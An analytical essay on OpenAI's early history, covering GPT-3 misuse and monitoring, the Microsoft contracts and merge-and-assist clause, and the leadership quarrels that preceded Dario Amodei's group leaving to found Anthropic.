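The best-known case of misuse involved AI Dungeon, a text adventure game by the Utah startup Latitude. Players typed what they wanted their character to do, and OpenAI's technology continued the story. Simonite (2021) reported in *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* that OpenAI gave Latitude early access to the commercial version of the technology in the summer of 2020 and cited the game in its marketing. In April 2021 it emerged that some players were using the game to generate sexual stories about children.

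OpenAI had found the stories through its monitoring and asked Latitude to add a filter. Players complained that the filter invaded their privacy and blocked innocent phrases, such as "8-year-old laptop". Robin told Shevlane that OpenAI had been "ahead of the curve" in watching for political content, but that this had somewhat surprised the staff.

Perhaps OpenAI should not have allowed the game. Its own guidance warned against programs that let people produce large amounts of text from any prompt, and a game in which players can type anything comes close to that. The company had made an exception for a popular customer and then advertised it. This supports the staff who thought the safeguards were too weak. But OpenAI detected the abuse and could insist on a change, which it could not have done if it had published the model's weights.

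A year later, eight OpenAI staff wrote in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that the company had stopped "hundreds of actors" who were trying to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for disinformation, and later for malicious software, but it also encountered spam for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies, which had been less prominent in its plans. It had limited the length of GPT-3's output because propagandists were known to write long articles, then found in a trial that such limits had little effect on how often customers broke the rules.

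The post supports Altman's argument that some problems become visible only when people use a system. OpenAI had studied disinformation with outside experts since before GPT-2 and still misjudged what customers would do. Its staff found that standard academic tests often failed to reflect the risks they saw in practice. A longer internal study that relied on the same experts and tests might have missed the same problems.

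But the post also contains two admissions that favor the critics. OpenAI had been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. It had also not filtered toxic material out of GPT-3's training text as thoroughly as it might have, because it had seen the model as "an internal research artifact rather than a production system". OpenAI could have found this second problem without any customers, since it knew how it had made the model, but it sold the model anyway. It could have offered a cleaner model if it had planned for a product from the start, or had waited and trained another version.

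Within about a year and a half of the launch, OpenAI had InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. It was less likely to produce harmful or false text, and developers overwhelmingly preferred it. It came out of research on long-term safety, much as Amodei had hoped when he argued for building a large model. If OpenAI had waited for InstructGPT, its first customers would have received a safer product. But the wait might have been longer than a year and a half, because OpenAI was using feedback from the API to improve its models.

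OpenAI was assessing its own policy and did not publish the figures needed to check its account. The "hundreds" of users it blocked are hard to interpret without knowing how many it missed. The evidence does suggest that GPT-3 did real but limited harm in its first two years, as Brown and colleagues had expected when they studied the threat in 2020. None of that harm resembled the catastrophe that most worried the safety group. The group could answer that it had never expected GPT-3 itself to cause one, and that it was concerned about how OpenAI would handle later models.

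### What rivals did

Amodei's plan depended on a lead over other laboratories, so the launch could also do damage by drawing their attention to large language models. Hao reports that it set off new interest in these models across the industry and helped persuade DeepMind to put more resources into them. Researchers at Facebook asked for similar resources, but the company's leaders were not interested, so the researchers scraped together computing power themselves. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, disliked OpenAI's approach and doubted that making models bigger would lead to real scientific progress. In China, Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu added large models to their research without dropping other projects. Most executives, like Google's leaders, committed fully to large models only after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

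By early 2022, according to Shevlane, DeepMind, Huawei and a South Korean company had built large models of the same kind, and Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia had built one with 530 billion parameters, three times the size of GPT-3. Two younger companies, Cohere in Canada and AI21 Labs in Israel, were selling access to similar models through their own APIs, with usage rules much like OpenAI's. AI21 had evidently studied those rules closely, since its own name in its terms of use was often a link to OpenAI's charter.

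These companies copied both OpenAI's business and its safeguards. Robin said that OpenAI had published its rules partly to influence how others managed language models. If rivals were going to build such models anyway, it was better for them to review their customers than to give the weights away. But the API had also given them a reason to build one, by showing that a large language model could attract paying customers.

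The effect of the API is hard to separate from that of the research behind it. Leahy, who was worried about AGI, thought that "99.9% of the damage" was done when the GPT-3 paper appeared, because it showed that scaling worked. But the public excitement came nearly two months after the paper, when people could see what the model did, which suggests that the API had more effect than he thought. Rivals could see from the API that GPT-3 was worth copying, though they could learn very little from it about how to do so.

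## The Microsoft deal and the power to stop a release

Almost eleven months before it launched the API, OpenAI signed a contract giving Microsoft rights to some of its future technology. Hao reports that several members of the safety group found out in 2019 that Altman had promised Microsoft more than they had realized. Such a promise can determine, before a model is built, whether the company will release it.

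Suppose a laboratory needs $1 billion for computers, and an investor offers the money in return for the right to sell the laboratory's next model. A year later the model is ready, but a researcher finds a safety problem and asks for a six-month delay. The chief executive would have to weigh the risk against the lost income even without the contract, but now he must also consider that a delay might break a promise to the investor, which supplies the laboratory's computers and may be about to give it more money. The researcher may never have seen the contract's terms. The wording of the contract matters because a clause letting the laboratory withhold any model it considers unsafe could avoid the problem.

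### What Microsoft bought

The publicly described terms sounded loose. Microsoft (2019) announced that the two companies would build supercomputing technology together, that OpenAI would move its services to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and that Microsoft would become OpenAI's "preferred partner" for commercializing new AI. The $1 billion was in cash, but Altman expected to spend most of it on computing power, according to SiliconANGLE (2019), so much of it would go back to Microsoft. When Kahn (2019) asked about OpenAI's founding ideals, Brockman replied that it had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". He said OpenAI would not grant a licence that was contrary to its mission.

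The contract itself set firmer terms, which a federal judge summarized in a January 2026 ruling on Musk's lawsuit (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw). Microsoft received a right to as much as $20 billion of OpenAI's profits and an exclusive licence to commercialize one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source. Both the nonprofit and the capped-profit company signed the agreement containing the licence. Musk lost the case in May 2026 (Michigan Public, 2026), but neither side disputed these terms.

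Brockman's answer is consistent with the contract if OpenAI could choose which model to license and could refuse on safety grounds. The judge's summary mentions no right of refusal, although a short summary might leave one out. If there was none, OpenAI had committed at least one model to a customer without knowing what the model could do.

OpenAI had some protection against its investors. In its 2018 term sheet, an exhibit in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), OpenAI told them that its mission took precedence over profit and that it might never make any. But Microsoft was also a licensee, and a licensee can insist on receiving the technology it was promised even if the company never makes a profit.

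The contract also gave Microsoft rights only to technology short of AGI, and it defined AGI in nearly the same words as the charter, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). If OpenAI's board declared that the company had built AGI, Microsoft would lose access to future models. The programmer Simon Willison has pointed out that such an agreement depends on knowing when AGI has arrived. The more immediate problem for the safety group was that the board could not have used this provision to keep GPT-3 from Microsoft, because nobody could plausibly call GPT-3 AGI.

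Microsoft was particularly interested in the models that Amodei's teams were building. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, reports that Bill Gates wanted Microsoft to develop its own AI, but Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Kevin Scott, the technology chief, overruled him. Nadella testified that they thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives. Scott had also become "very, very worried" about how far ahead Google was in training models. Amodei wanted to build large language models and keep them inside OpenAI for a time, while Microsoft was paying for the right to use them.

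### The merge-and-assist clause

OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, and to help that rival instead. This merge-and-assist clause was meant to prevent two laboratories from neglecting safety because each feared finishing second.

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz revealed in The New Yorker that Amodei and Altman had fallen out over the merge-and-assist clause. The reporters had obtained more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while at OpenAI, according to Tech Brew. The blogger Zvi quotes the main passages in *OpenAI #16*. During the negotiations with Microsoft, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to keep the clause, and Altman agreed to it. In June 2019, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered an added provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger.

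"Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. By his account, Altman denied the provision existed when he raised it. Amodei then read the passage aloud from the contract and made another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman says he does not remember this.

An internal OpenAI memo from the same month supports Amodei on the provision itself. According to GeekWire, the memo gave Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions", which included any merger, dissolution or change to the company's structure. These decisions needed the consent of limited partners (the outside investors) who had together contributed more than half of the partners' money. Microsoft had a veto because its $1 billion was 85% of the total.

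The memo does not show what Altman said when Amodei confronted him. Amodei's notes are better evidence than a recollection from 2026 would be, but he wrote them as one party to the quarrel and now runs a competitor. A lie would also have been odd, since anyone with the contract could check. Altman may have forgotten the provision or not understood that it covered the charter's promise. Neither explanation would have reassured Amodei much, because he had put that promise first on his list and Altman had agreed to keep it.

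Amodei's figure of 80% looks too high. Investors often ask for a veto over mergers, since a merger can change what they own. Even with Microsoft's veto, OpenAI could have stopped competing with a rival and shared its research without merging. But the veto was most likely to matter in the case that people at OpenAI worried about most. In 2019 the obvious candidate to reach AGI first was DeepMind, which belonged to Google. Microsoft was investing partly because it feared falling behind Google, so it would have had a strong reason to block a merger between OpenAI and DeepMind.

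The provision gave Microsoft no say over when OpenAI released a model. It mattered to the later dispute over GPT-3 because it raised the question of whether OpenAI would keep its written commitments when negotiating with an investor. Amodei's list is one of the few known records of what he asked for at the time. His highest-ranked demand would have obliged OpenAI to give up the race in some circumstances. That fits the arguments about governance and safety priorities better than a complaint about the timing of a product.

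### Karnofsky's disputed vote

Holden Karnofsky, a director of the nonprofit, had earlier objected to the creation of the capped-profit company that made Microsoft's investment possible. He argued that the new arrangement severely undervalued the nonprofit. "I can't do that in good faith," he said, in the passage from Farrow and Marantz that Zvi quotes.

According to the FindLaw ruling, the nonprofit transferred all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the new company. In return it kept control and a claim on any profits left after investors had reached their caps. But the combined cap was more than $250 billion, so the nonprofit would receive none of these profits until the company had become one of the most profitable in history. GeekWire reports that in July 2019 Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, noted that the cap was "larger than 90% of public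 companies" and doubted that it was very constraining or very altruistic.

OpenAI replied that AGI would be worth many times the cap, so most of its value would still go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit also needed the investment, since a larger share of a company that could not afford computers might have been worth nothing. Whether the nonprofit got a fair price therefore depended on how likely OpenAI was to succeed, which nobody could estimate confidently in 2019. Karnofsky's objection was reasonable, but the figures are not enough to prove him right.

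People also disagree about how Karnofsky voted. According to notes taken at the time, he voted against the structure. A lawyer for the board then said that his dissent "might be a flag to investigate further" whether the structure was legitimate. The minutes list his vote as an abstention, apparently without his consent. Farrow and Marantz called this a potential falsification of business records. OpenAI gave them the minutes and said that several employees remembered him abstaining.

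The minutes cannot settle the matter, because the accusation is that somebody entered the wrong vote in them. The employees' memories are independent evidence, but they date from years later, and OpenAI chose to cite them. The notes made at the time seem somewhat stronger. They also fit what is known of Karnofsky's views. Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk, wrote in an email among The Verge's exhibits that Altman had described Karnofsky in September 2017 as "irked" by the plan for a for-profit company and possibly willing to donate more if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. This is a second-hand report, however, and a director can dislike a plan and still abstain.

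Abstaining rather than voting against the structure mattered, even though one vote did not change the outcome, because the board was supposed to check the company's executives and investors. A recorded vote against the structure could have led a regulator or a later director to ask why an experienced grantmaker thought the charity was getting a bad price, while an abstention was much less likely to prompt that question.

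### The exclusive licence to GPT-3

On 22 September 2020, three months after the API launch, the companies announced that OpenAI was licensing GPT-3 to Microsoft. Microsoft (2020) used "exclusively" in its headline. OpenAI left the word out of its announcement, described the licence as part of the partnership agreed in 2019, and assured developers that their access would not change.

Ordinary customers could use GPT-3 only through the API, but Microsoft received the model itself. "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products," Altman wrote to Musk that October, in text messages included in The Verge's list. A company with its own copy can run the model in its software without sending requests through OpenAI, so the API's waitlist, reviews and monitoring would not automatically apply. OpenAI may have imposed other conditions on Microsoft, but neither company mentioned any in its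 announcement.

The two companies also wrote about GPT-3 differently. OpenAI's reviewers treated an open-ended program as a warning sign. Scott, who wrote Microsoft's announcement, looked forward to uses that "we haven't even imagined yet" and wanted to make Microsoft's AI platform available to everyone from researchers to hobbyists, though he added that this had to happen responsibly.

OpenAI kept the right to develop GPT-3 and its successors and to offer them through the API. "Exclusive" meant no other company would get a licence like Microsoft's. Nothing changed for most developers, and OpenAI had not planned to give them the weights anyway.

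Critics were more concerned with what the licence implied about OpenAI. MIT Technology Review, in *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020), wrote that a laboratory meant to benefit humanity was now "simply benefiting one of the richest companies in the world". Musk called the licence "the opposite of open" and OpenAI "essentially captured by Microsoft". He was not a neutral critic, since he had proposed a few years earlier that OpenAI attach itself to his own company, Tesla. But Microsoft's executives also worried about how the deal looked. Notes from an October 2020 meeting record them discussing the idea that they were "effectively owning" OpenAI, and Nadella wanted to think through Musk's complaint.

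Altman defended the deal to Musk, writing that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind "without many billions of dollars" and that Microsoft was still the best way to get them "with the least compromise". He added that OpenAI retained the "autonomy to release our work ourselves". Musk answered that OpenAI should avoid looking hypocritical and suggested that it at least change its name.

Altman's assurance about autonomy would have done little to reassure the safety group. Musk was complaining that OpenAI had become too closed, so Altman emphasized that it could still release its models, whereas Amodei had wanted OpenAI to be free to withhold them. Once Microsoft had a copy of GPT-3, it would still have the model even if OpenAI closed the API.

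GPT-3 may have been the model that OpenAI owed Microsoft under the 2019 contract. The contract provided for an exclusive licence to one model, and OpenAI linked the GPT-3 licence to that partnership. But the judge's summary does not identify the model, and OpenAI could have negotiated the GPT-3 licence separately. If it was the same licence, OpenAI had committed to it about ten months before publishing the GPT-3 paper, and an objection in 2020 to handing over the model would have come too late. Even in that case, the known terms did not require OpenAI to open an API to the public. OpenAI chose to do that, partly to please Microsoft.

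### How far the deal explains the departures

Amodei stayed at OpenAI for another seventeen months after it announced the deal, which is the strongest reason to doubt that he left because of it. During that time he became vice president of research and used Microsoft's supercomputer to build GPT-3. He has since denied that the deal was why he left. His list of demands also suggests that he did not oppose the investment altogether, since he would then have had little reason to negotiate its conditions. He needed an enormous amount of computing power, and Microsoft was willing to provide it.

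He could still have objected to what Altman gave away, and to how he learned of it. The deal connects the argument over deployment with the argument over governance because a promise of access limits later decisions about release, and the people who negotiate the promise may not be the ones who will study the model. When the argument over GPT-3 began, members of the group already believed they had misunderstood one set of terms. By their account, Altman then treated that launch as settled too. The Microsoft deal probably damaged their trust in him more than it made them want to leave at once.

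Microsoft has maintained that it never controlled OpenAI. Nadella testified in 2026 that the agreements gave Microsoft broad access to technology but no operational control, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026). Another Microsoft executive said the company had "zero voting rights". It had no seat on the board, though Brockman told Kahn in 2019 that it was entitled to one. The known terms did not let Microsoft order OpenAI to release a model. Its influence came from the licence, the veto over major decisions, and OpenAI's need for more money.

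That need was growing as the group prepared to leave. In late October 2020, Altman asked Musk for advice about another investment from Microsoft. The following February, he told Microsoft's negotiators that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The companies completed the deal, worth up to $2 billion, in March 2021. It expanded Microsoft's rights to commercialize OpenAI's technology. There is no public evidence that the new negotiations influenced Amodei's decision. But anyone at OpenAI who knew of them in late 2020 had reason to expect that the company would have more promises to keep the next time someone raised a safety objection.

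## Conflicts over trust, credit and control among OpenAI's leaders

Before the Microsoft negotiations, Amodei had considered quitting over one of Brockman's ideas and had bargained with Altman over who would run OpenAI. Hagey and Jin's Wall Street Journal investigation gives the fullest account of these quarrels. It describes what Amodei and Brockman each privately thought, which suggests that people close to both men talked to the reporters. By then OpenAI and Anthropic were openly hostile. Amodei had compared Altman's court battle with Musk to the fight between Hitler and Stalin, and had called OpenAI "mendacious" in a post to colleagues.

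### Whom to tell first

In early 2016, Dario and Daniela Amodei were living in a group house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco with Karnofsky, then Daniela's fiancé. Brockman, who knew Daniela from Stripe, visited regularly. He had tried to recruit Dario for OpenAI's founding team the year before. Through Karnofsky he had become interested in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to calculate how to do the most good and began worrying about AI early.

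One day the three men argued about what AI developers owed the public. Brockman thought that if the technology was going to change everyone's life, the developers had to inform all 300 million Americans. Dario and Karnofsky doubted it was wise to broadcast the boldest predictions. Dario thought it better to tell the government first about sensitive subjects, such as how fast AI was developing.

Brockman concluded that the other two did not want the public to know what was happening. Years later, he came to see the conversation as an example of a basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. But Amodei's reported position was only about who should be told first, and he has since become one of the most outspoken people on the effects of AI.

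The earlier argument was a real disagreement about policy, and it resembles the later one over GPT-3, when Amodei again wanted a small group to examine something before everyone else got it. But within months he had joined OpenAI, where he and Brockman stayed up late training programs to play video games, so the argument probably seems more important now than it did then.

### The layoffs and the plan to sell AGI

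Universe, an early OpenAI project meant to train programs to play games and use computers as people do, was failing by 2017. Musk, who was then providing most of OpenAI's money, asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing every employee and what each had contributed. OpenAI then dismissed between 10% and 20% of its 60 staff, including one who later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei watched his colleagues go one by one and thought the dismissals were needlessly cruel.

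The layoffs, which were unrelated to the dangers of AI, damaged the staff's confidence in Brockman and Sutskever, even though Musk had asked for the list.

That autumn, Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on ethics and policy. In a presentation to the leaders on how to avoid an arms race, Hedley suggested that OpenAI could bring AI companies together and eventually help them coordinate with governments. Brockman saw a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman proposed selling it to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, including Russia and China, so as not to upset the balance between them. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered resigning.

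Reporters disagree about how far the idea went. Hagey and Jin write that people at OpenAI discussed it briefly. In the New Yorker article that Zvi quotes, Farrow and Marantz report that executives grew more excited about what staff called the "countries plan" and discussed it with at least one potential donor. Clark, then the policy director, told Farrow and Marantz that Brockman wanted to create "a prisoner's dilemma" in which every nation would need to fund OpenAI. Each government might prefer that nobody paid, but none could risk being left without AGI if its rivals did. This is compatible with Brockman's stated concern for stability, since the balance between the powers might survive if they all paid, even though they would be paying out of fear.

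Brockman says he never seriously considered auctioning AI to governments. An OpenAI representative told The New Yorker that staff had merely discussed ways to encourage cooperation between nations, something like an International Space Station for AI. Zvi thinks the reporting shows the plan was "actually rather serious". He is probably right that it went beyond idle talk, since somebody explained it in detail at a company meeting. But there is no public evidence that OpenAI offered AGI to any government, and Clark now works for Anthropic.

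OpenAI dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley believed that Altman was more worried about losing staff than about causing a war between great powers. Unlike the quarrel over the layoffs, this one was clearly about safety and governance, because it concerned who would get a technology that everyone in the room considered extremely dangerous. Staff also learned that they could change a decision by threatening to leave.

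### Altman's two promises

After Musk left in early 2018, Altman took a larger part in running OpenAI. He and Amodei met and agreed that the staff had lost confidence in Brockman and Sutskever because of the layoffs. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that those two would not be in charge, and Altman promised.

Amodei soon learned that Altman had promised Brockman and Sutskever something different. At a meeting about who would report to whom, Brockman mentioned that Altman had said the two of them could fire him if they ever thought he was doing a bad job.

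All three men have confirmed such an understanding but describe it differently. Farrow and Marantz call it a secret deal in which Altman got the title of chief executive and agreed to resign if the other two thought it necessary. Altman disputes this and says he took the job only because he was asked to. Brockman says the arrangement was informal, that Altman offered it unprompted, and that he and Sutskever objected. In the passage Zvi quotes, Brockman calls the offer "purely altruistic".

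Strictly speaking, Altman could have kept both promises, because Brockman and Sutskever could have stayed out of management and still had the power to remove him. But Amodei had wanted to reduce their authority, and he would probably not have accepted Altman's promise so readily if he had known about that power. The arrangement also bypassed the board, which was responsible for deciding whether to keep the chief executive. According to Farrow and Marantz, the directors were alarmed when they found out.

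Amodei's demand was partly about his own position, since he was negotiating over who would have authority over him. But the arrangement raised a governance question regardless of his motives.

Amodei later decided that he should have been suspicious sooner. In January 2018, Altman had pitched wealthy guests at a Los Angeles hotel a cryptocurrency that buyers could exchange for the attention of a future AGI. In the notes that The New Yorker obtained, Amodei calls this, "in retrospect", one of many red flags. He must therefore have written some of the notes well after the events, when he already distrusted Altman. They are still valuable evidence, but not all of them record what he thought at the time.

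### Keeping Brockman off the language models

The next fight was over the project that led to GPT-3. Daniela Amodei, whom Brockman had recruited to OpenAI, led the project with Alec Radford, a researcher who had laid the groundwork for the company's GPT models. Brockman wanted to join, but Dario, by then research director, did not want him involved at all.

Brockman appealed to Altman, who lobbied Dario to let Brockman join the project. Daniela told Brockman that he could not work on it. When Altman asked her whether any arrangement could work, she offered to step down as the project's head rather than accept Brockman. Altman asked her to stay and said he would find another way.

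Dario then explained at a staff meeting why he was excluding Brockman. One reason was that Radford did not want to work with Brockman. Radford was mortified, and Hagey and Jin write that he felt the executives were using his preferences in a proxy war. Altman and Brockman gave in.

The Amodeis may have had good reasons. Farrow and Marantz report that some researchers found Brockman abrasive, and complaints about him continued after the siblings left. Transformer's *Book Review* (2025) of Hagey's Altman biography, *The Optimist*, and Hao's *Empire of AI* notes that in 2023 Sutskever accused Brockman of a pattern of "bullying". According to the review, Hagey found that Altman would not deal with conflicts between executives, especially those involving Brockman. If so, the Amodeis could reasonably have thought that nobody would restrain Brockman once he joined.

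But they were also excluding a co-founder from the company's most promising research, and Dario used a colleague's private feelings to do it. The only one of Dario's reasons that Hagey and Jin specify is Radford's reluctance to work with Brockman, which has no obvious connection with safety. Control of the project still mattered for safety because the people who ran it would decide how quickly the models grew and what researchers tested, though they would have much less power over what happened to a finished model.

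### Credit and the promotion

Amodei's standing rose with GPT-2, but he told people that Altman played down his contribution. He was annoyed when Brockman went on a podcast and discussed subjects such as OpenAI's charter, to which Amodei had contributed more. In 2018, Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide for an important meeting. When Amodei asked who the slides were for, he learned that Brockman and Altman were going to see Barack Obama, and he was angry that they had not kept him informed.

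The complaint about the podcast may have been about more than vanity. By his own account, Amodei had begun drafting the charter himself in early 2018 and had spent weeks arguing for its merge-and-assist clause. He could have worried that someone less committed to the charter's promises would explain them more loosely. The Obama episode is harder to explain as a matter of principle. Amodei had wanted governments to hear about AI early, but Obama had left office, and Amodei's reported complaint was that he had been left out, not that Brockman would give bad advice.

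In 2019, Amodei asked Altman to make him vice president of research. Altman agreed and emailed the board that November to explain the terms. Amodei would report directly to Altman and receive the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei had agreed not to "denigrate projects he doesn't believe in" that other people wanted to pursue.

This email is among the best evidence about the quarrels because Altman wrote it at the time, for people who could ask Amodei whether it was accurate. The terms Altman reported concern rank, publicity and manners, not safety, the charter or the release of models. But a few months earlier, Amodei had fought Altman over safety terms in the Microsoft deal. He evidently cared about both sets of issues and sometimes negotiated for them separately.

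Amodei's promise not to denigrate projects may have covered only other teams' research, in which case Altman was asking for ordinary courtesy from an executive who could be scathing. If it also covered products, the promise would have made it harder for Amodei to object when OpenAI decided to sell GPT-3 the following year. Altman's wording, about what others "want to bet on", sounds more like research but could cover both.

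### The accusation of plotting

The promotion kept the peace for only a few months. In early 2020, Altman called Dario and Daniela into a conference room and accused them of working against him. There are three descriptions of what he accused them of:

- Hagey and Jin write that he accused them of plotting against him by encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him.
- In Dario's notes, as Zvi quotes them from The New Yorker, Altman said he had it on "good authority" that they were plotting a coup.
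- Altman says that he accused them only of "political behavior".

The two published accounts largely agree on what happened next. The siblings denied the charge. Altman said he had heard it from another senior executive, so Daniela brought the executive into the room, and she said she knew nothing about it. Altman then denied naming her as his source. "You just said that," Daniela replied, according to a person later briefed on the meeting. Hagey and Jin report that both siblings began shouting at him.

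The agreement between the two accounts is weaker evidence than it appears, because both may come from the Amodeis or people they confided in. The executive could settle much of the disagreement, but neither account names her. Altman told The New Yorker only that the story was not quite how he remembered it, and his correction concerned the wording of his accusation. He does not appear to have explained why the executive contradicted him.

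The wording matters because employees are entitled to complain to the board about a chief executive, and calling such complaints a coup would treat the board's supervision as disloyalty. According to Hao, Amodei took concerns about Altman to individual directors, though perhaps not until after this meeting, and one director, Karnofsky, was Amodei's brother-in-law. Altman had some reason to worry about what the board was hearing, and "political behavior" would be a fair, if unfriendly, description of an organized campaign.

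In the autumn of 2023, Sutskever, another OpenAI leader, made a similar complaint about Altman in a 52-page memo to the independent directors, accusing him of lying and of "pitting his execs against one another". The board dismissed Altman that November and reinstated him within five days. A lawyer for OpenAI questioned Sutskever about the memo in October 2025, and the transcript, *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, shows that his examples included "Daniela versus Mira". But he had heard of that conflict only from Mira Murati. He testified that the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

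According to Sutskever's memo, Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever had criticized Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. Asked whether they were fair, Sutskever said he did not know them precisely, but his overall sense was that they were not and that Altman should have "rejected them outright".

Sutskever had reason to dislike the conditions because, as chief scientist, he would have lost authority to Dario. He also still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. But he had wanted the board to dismiss Altman, so he had no obvious motive to make Altman look good at Dario's expense. He said that Dario was trying to take over and that Altman let the conflict drag on, and both could be true.

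### The peer reviews

By March 2020, the executives were getting on so badly that Altman asked them to write reviews of one another. Brockman wrote a long review of Daniela, accusing her of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. He first showed it to Altman, who called it "tough but fair". Daniela answered with a long, point-by-point rebuttal. The argument became so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw his review.

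Brockman's complaint could describe an office rivalry or a dispute about safety. A rule requiring approval before a team starts a project, for example, can frustrate people who want to begin and reassure those worried about the risks. The processes may also have been about hiring, which Daniela had overseen too, but Hagey and Jin do not identify them.

A chief executive may sensibly read harsh feedback before an employee sends it, as Altman did. But he had asked for the reviews because his executives were fighting, and he then privately told one side that its attack was fair. If Daniela learned of this, she could hardly have seen him as neutral.

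### When a personal quarrel becomes a safety problem

According to Hao's *Gods and Demons*, Amodei saw Altman's evasions as immoral behavior that could jeopardize humanity's future, though others might have seen them as ordinary maneuvering by a Silicon Valley executive. If one person may someday decide whether to release a dangerous system, his colleagues need to be able to trust him when he says that somebody has tested it. Goldman (2026) similarly argued that the deeper problem in OpenAI and Anthropic's later feud over military contracts was the concentration of power over AI in so few people.

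This reasoning is sound up to a point, but it can make almost any grievance look like a matter of principle. An executive who believes that humanity's future depends on who runs a laboratory can easily convince himself that promoting him would make AI safer. Hao observes that both camps claimed a moral authority to keep AI under their own control. One way to separate the motives is to ask whether Amodei would have had the same complaint at a company that made accounting software. He would probably still have been upset by the layoffs, the Obama meeting and the lack of credit. The plan to sell AGI and Microsoft's veto over mergers troubled him because of what OpenAI was trying to build. The fights over the language project and his reporting line are harder to classify, because the authority he wanted included control over powerful models.

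Altman's defenders explain his conduct more kindly. Transformer quotes a partner at Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman used to run, who called him moral but "conflict avoidant" and so quick that he sometimes "breaks trust". Altman has also said he used to avoid conflict too much. Conflict avoidance would explain why Amodei and Brockman each came away from him in 2018 with an assurance they liked. It explains the conference room confrontation less well, since Altman started it. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Altman rejected testimony that he was dishonest and told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", Fortune (2026) reported.

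His colleagues would have had a similar problem either way, because people can't rely on a chief executive's incompatible promises, whether he makes them to avoid disappointing anyone or to deceive. A direct line to the board or a written veto would protect his colleagues in both cases.

All of this had happened by the end of March 2020, more than two months before OpenAI opened the API, so the launch cannot have started the breakdown. Amodei had stayed through four years of quarrels and had often got something he wanted. OpenAI dropped the plan to sell AGI, Altman kept Brockman off the language project, and Amodei got his promotion. But when he wanted to delay the release of GPT-3, OpenAI went ahead anyway.

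## How the group left and on what terms Amodei would have stayed

Amodei stayed at OpenAI for a time after it overruled him on GPT-3. By then he had allies throughout the company, a group some colleagues called "the pandas" because he loved the animal. Clark told Big Technology that the group spent half its time trying to convince other people of its views and half working. Amodei and others also complained about Altman to individual directors, but no published account describes the board acting on the complaints.

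### From complaints to a plan

Hao reports that Amodei first suggested leaving to Jared Kaplan, a close friend and former roommate from graduate school who worked part time at OpenAI. Amodei asked whether they had to keep fighting for better safety practices there or could pursue their own vision elsewhere. He then brought in Daniela, Clark and a few researchers, engineers and others who shared his views on safety. By this time, the siblings were describing Altman's tactics to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse".

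After several discussions, the group decided that if they were going to leave, they had to do it soon. "We're on a clock," one of them told Hao. The scaling laws implied that the best models would keep getting more expensive to train, so each year a new company would find it harder to catch up.

GPT-3 had taken 50% to 60% of OpenAI's computing power and cost tens of millions of dollars, according to Big Technology. At the same prices, a model trained with ten times as much computation would cost hundreds of millions. A group of well-known researchers could hope to raise tens of millions, but raising hundreds of millions would be far harder for a company with no product.

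This explains why they hurried, though not why they wanted to leave. It also shows that Amodei's group wanted to build models that could compete with OpenAI's, since researchers who planned to study safety in theory would have had little reason to worry about the price of training a model.

Hagey and Jin write that the group formed in late 2020, when the pandemic had everyone working over video calls. That was several months after the API launch, but Amodei had considered resigning as early as 2017, so he may have begun thinking about a rival company before OpenAI sold anything.

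Daniela led the exit negotiations with the group's lawyers. The terms are not public. There is no evidence that they limited what the two sides could say about each other, though such limits would help explain why the people who left did not criticize OpenAI publicly at first.

### What Amodei asked for

Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. According to Hagey and Jin, Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board and did not have to work with Brockman, with whom he had been quarrelling for years.

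Since late 2019 Amodei had reported to Altman, who could overrule him. According to Big Technology, the matters outside Amodei's control included personnel, the timing of releases, how OpenAI deployed its technology and how it presented itself to the world. Reporting to the board instead would not have put him in charge of these, but he could have taken disagreements with Altman to the directors, who would have had to choose between the two men.

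The two demands were hard to combine because Brockman chaired the board, so Amodei would have been reporting to a board led by the man he refused to work with. Brockman would probably have had to give up at least one of his posts, and perhaps leave the company.

Sutskever put it more bluntly in his 2023 memo, writing that Amodei wanted to control all research and have Brockman fired. But in his deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever conceded that he did not have "precise enough knowledge" of the conditions.

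In both accounts, Amodei asked for more authority and for Brockman to be kept away from him or removed. But Hagey and Jin do not mention control of all research, and Sutskever did not mention the board. The accounts may describe different moments. Hagey and Jin describe a conversation near the end, while Sutskever did not say when Amodei set his conditions. Sutskever blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them, which suggests that they remained open for some time.

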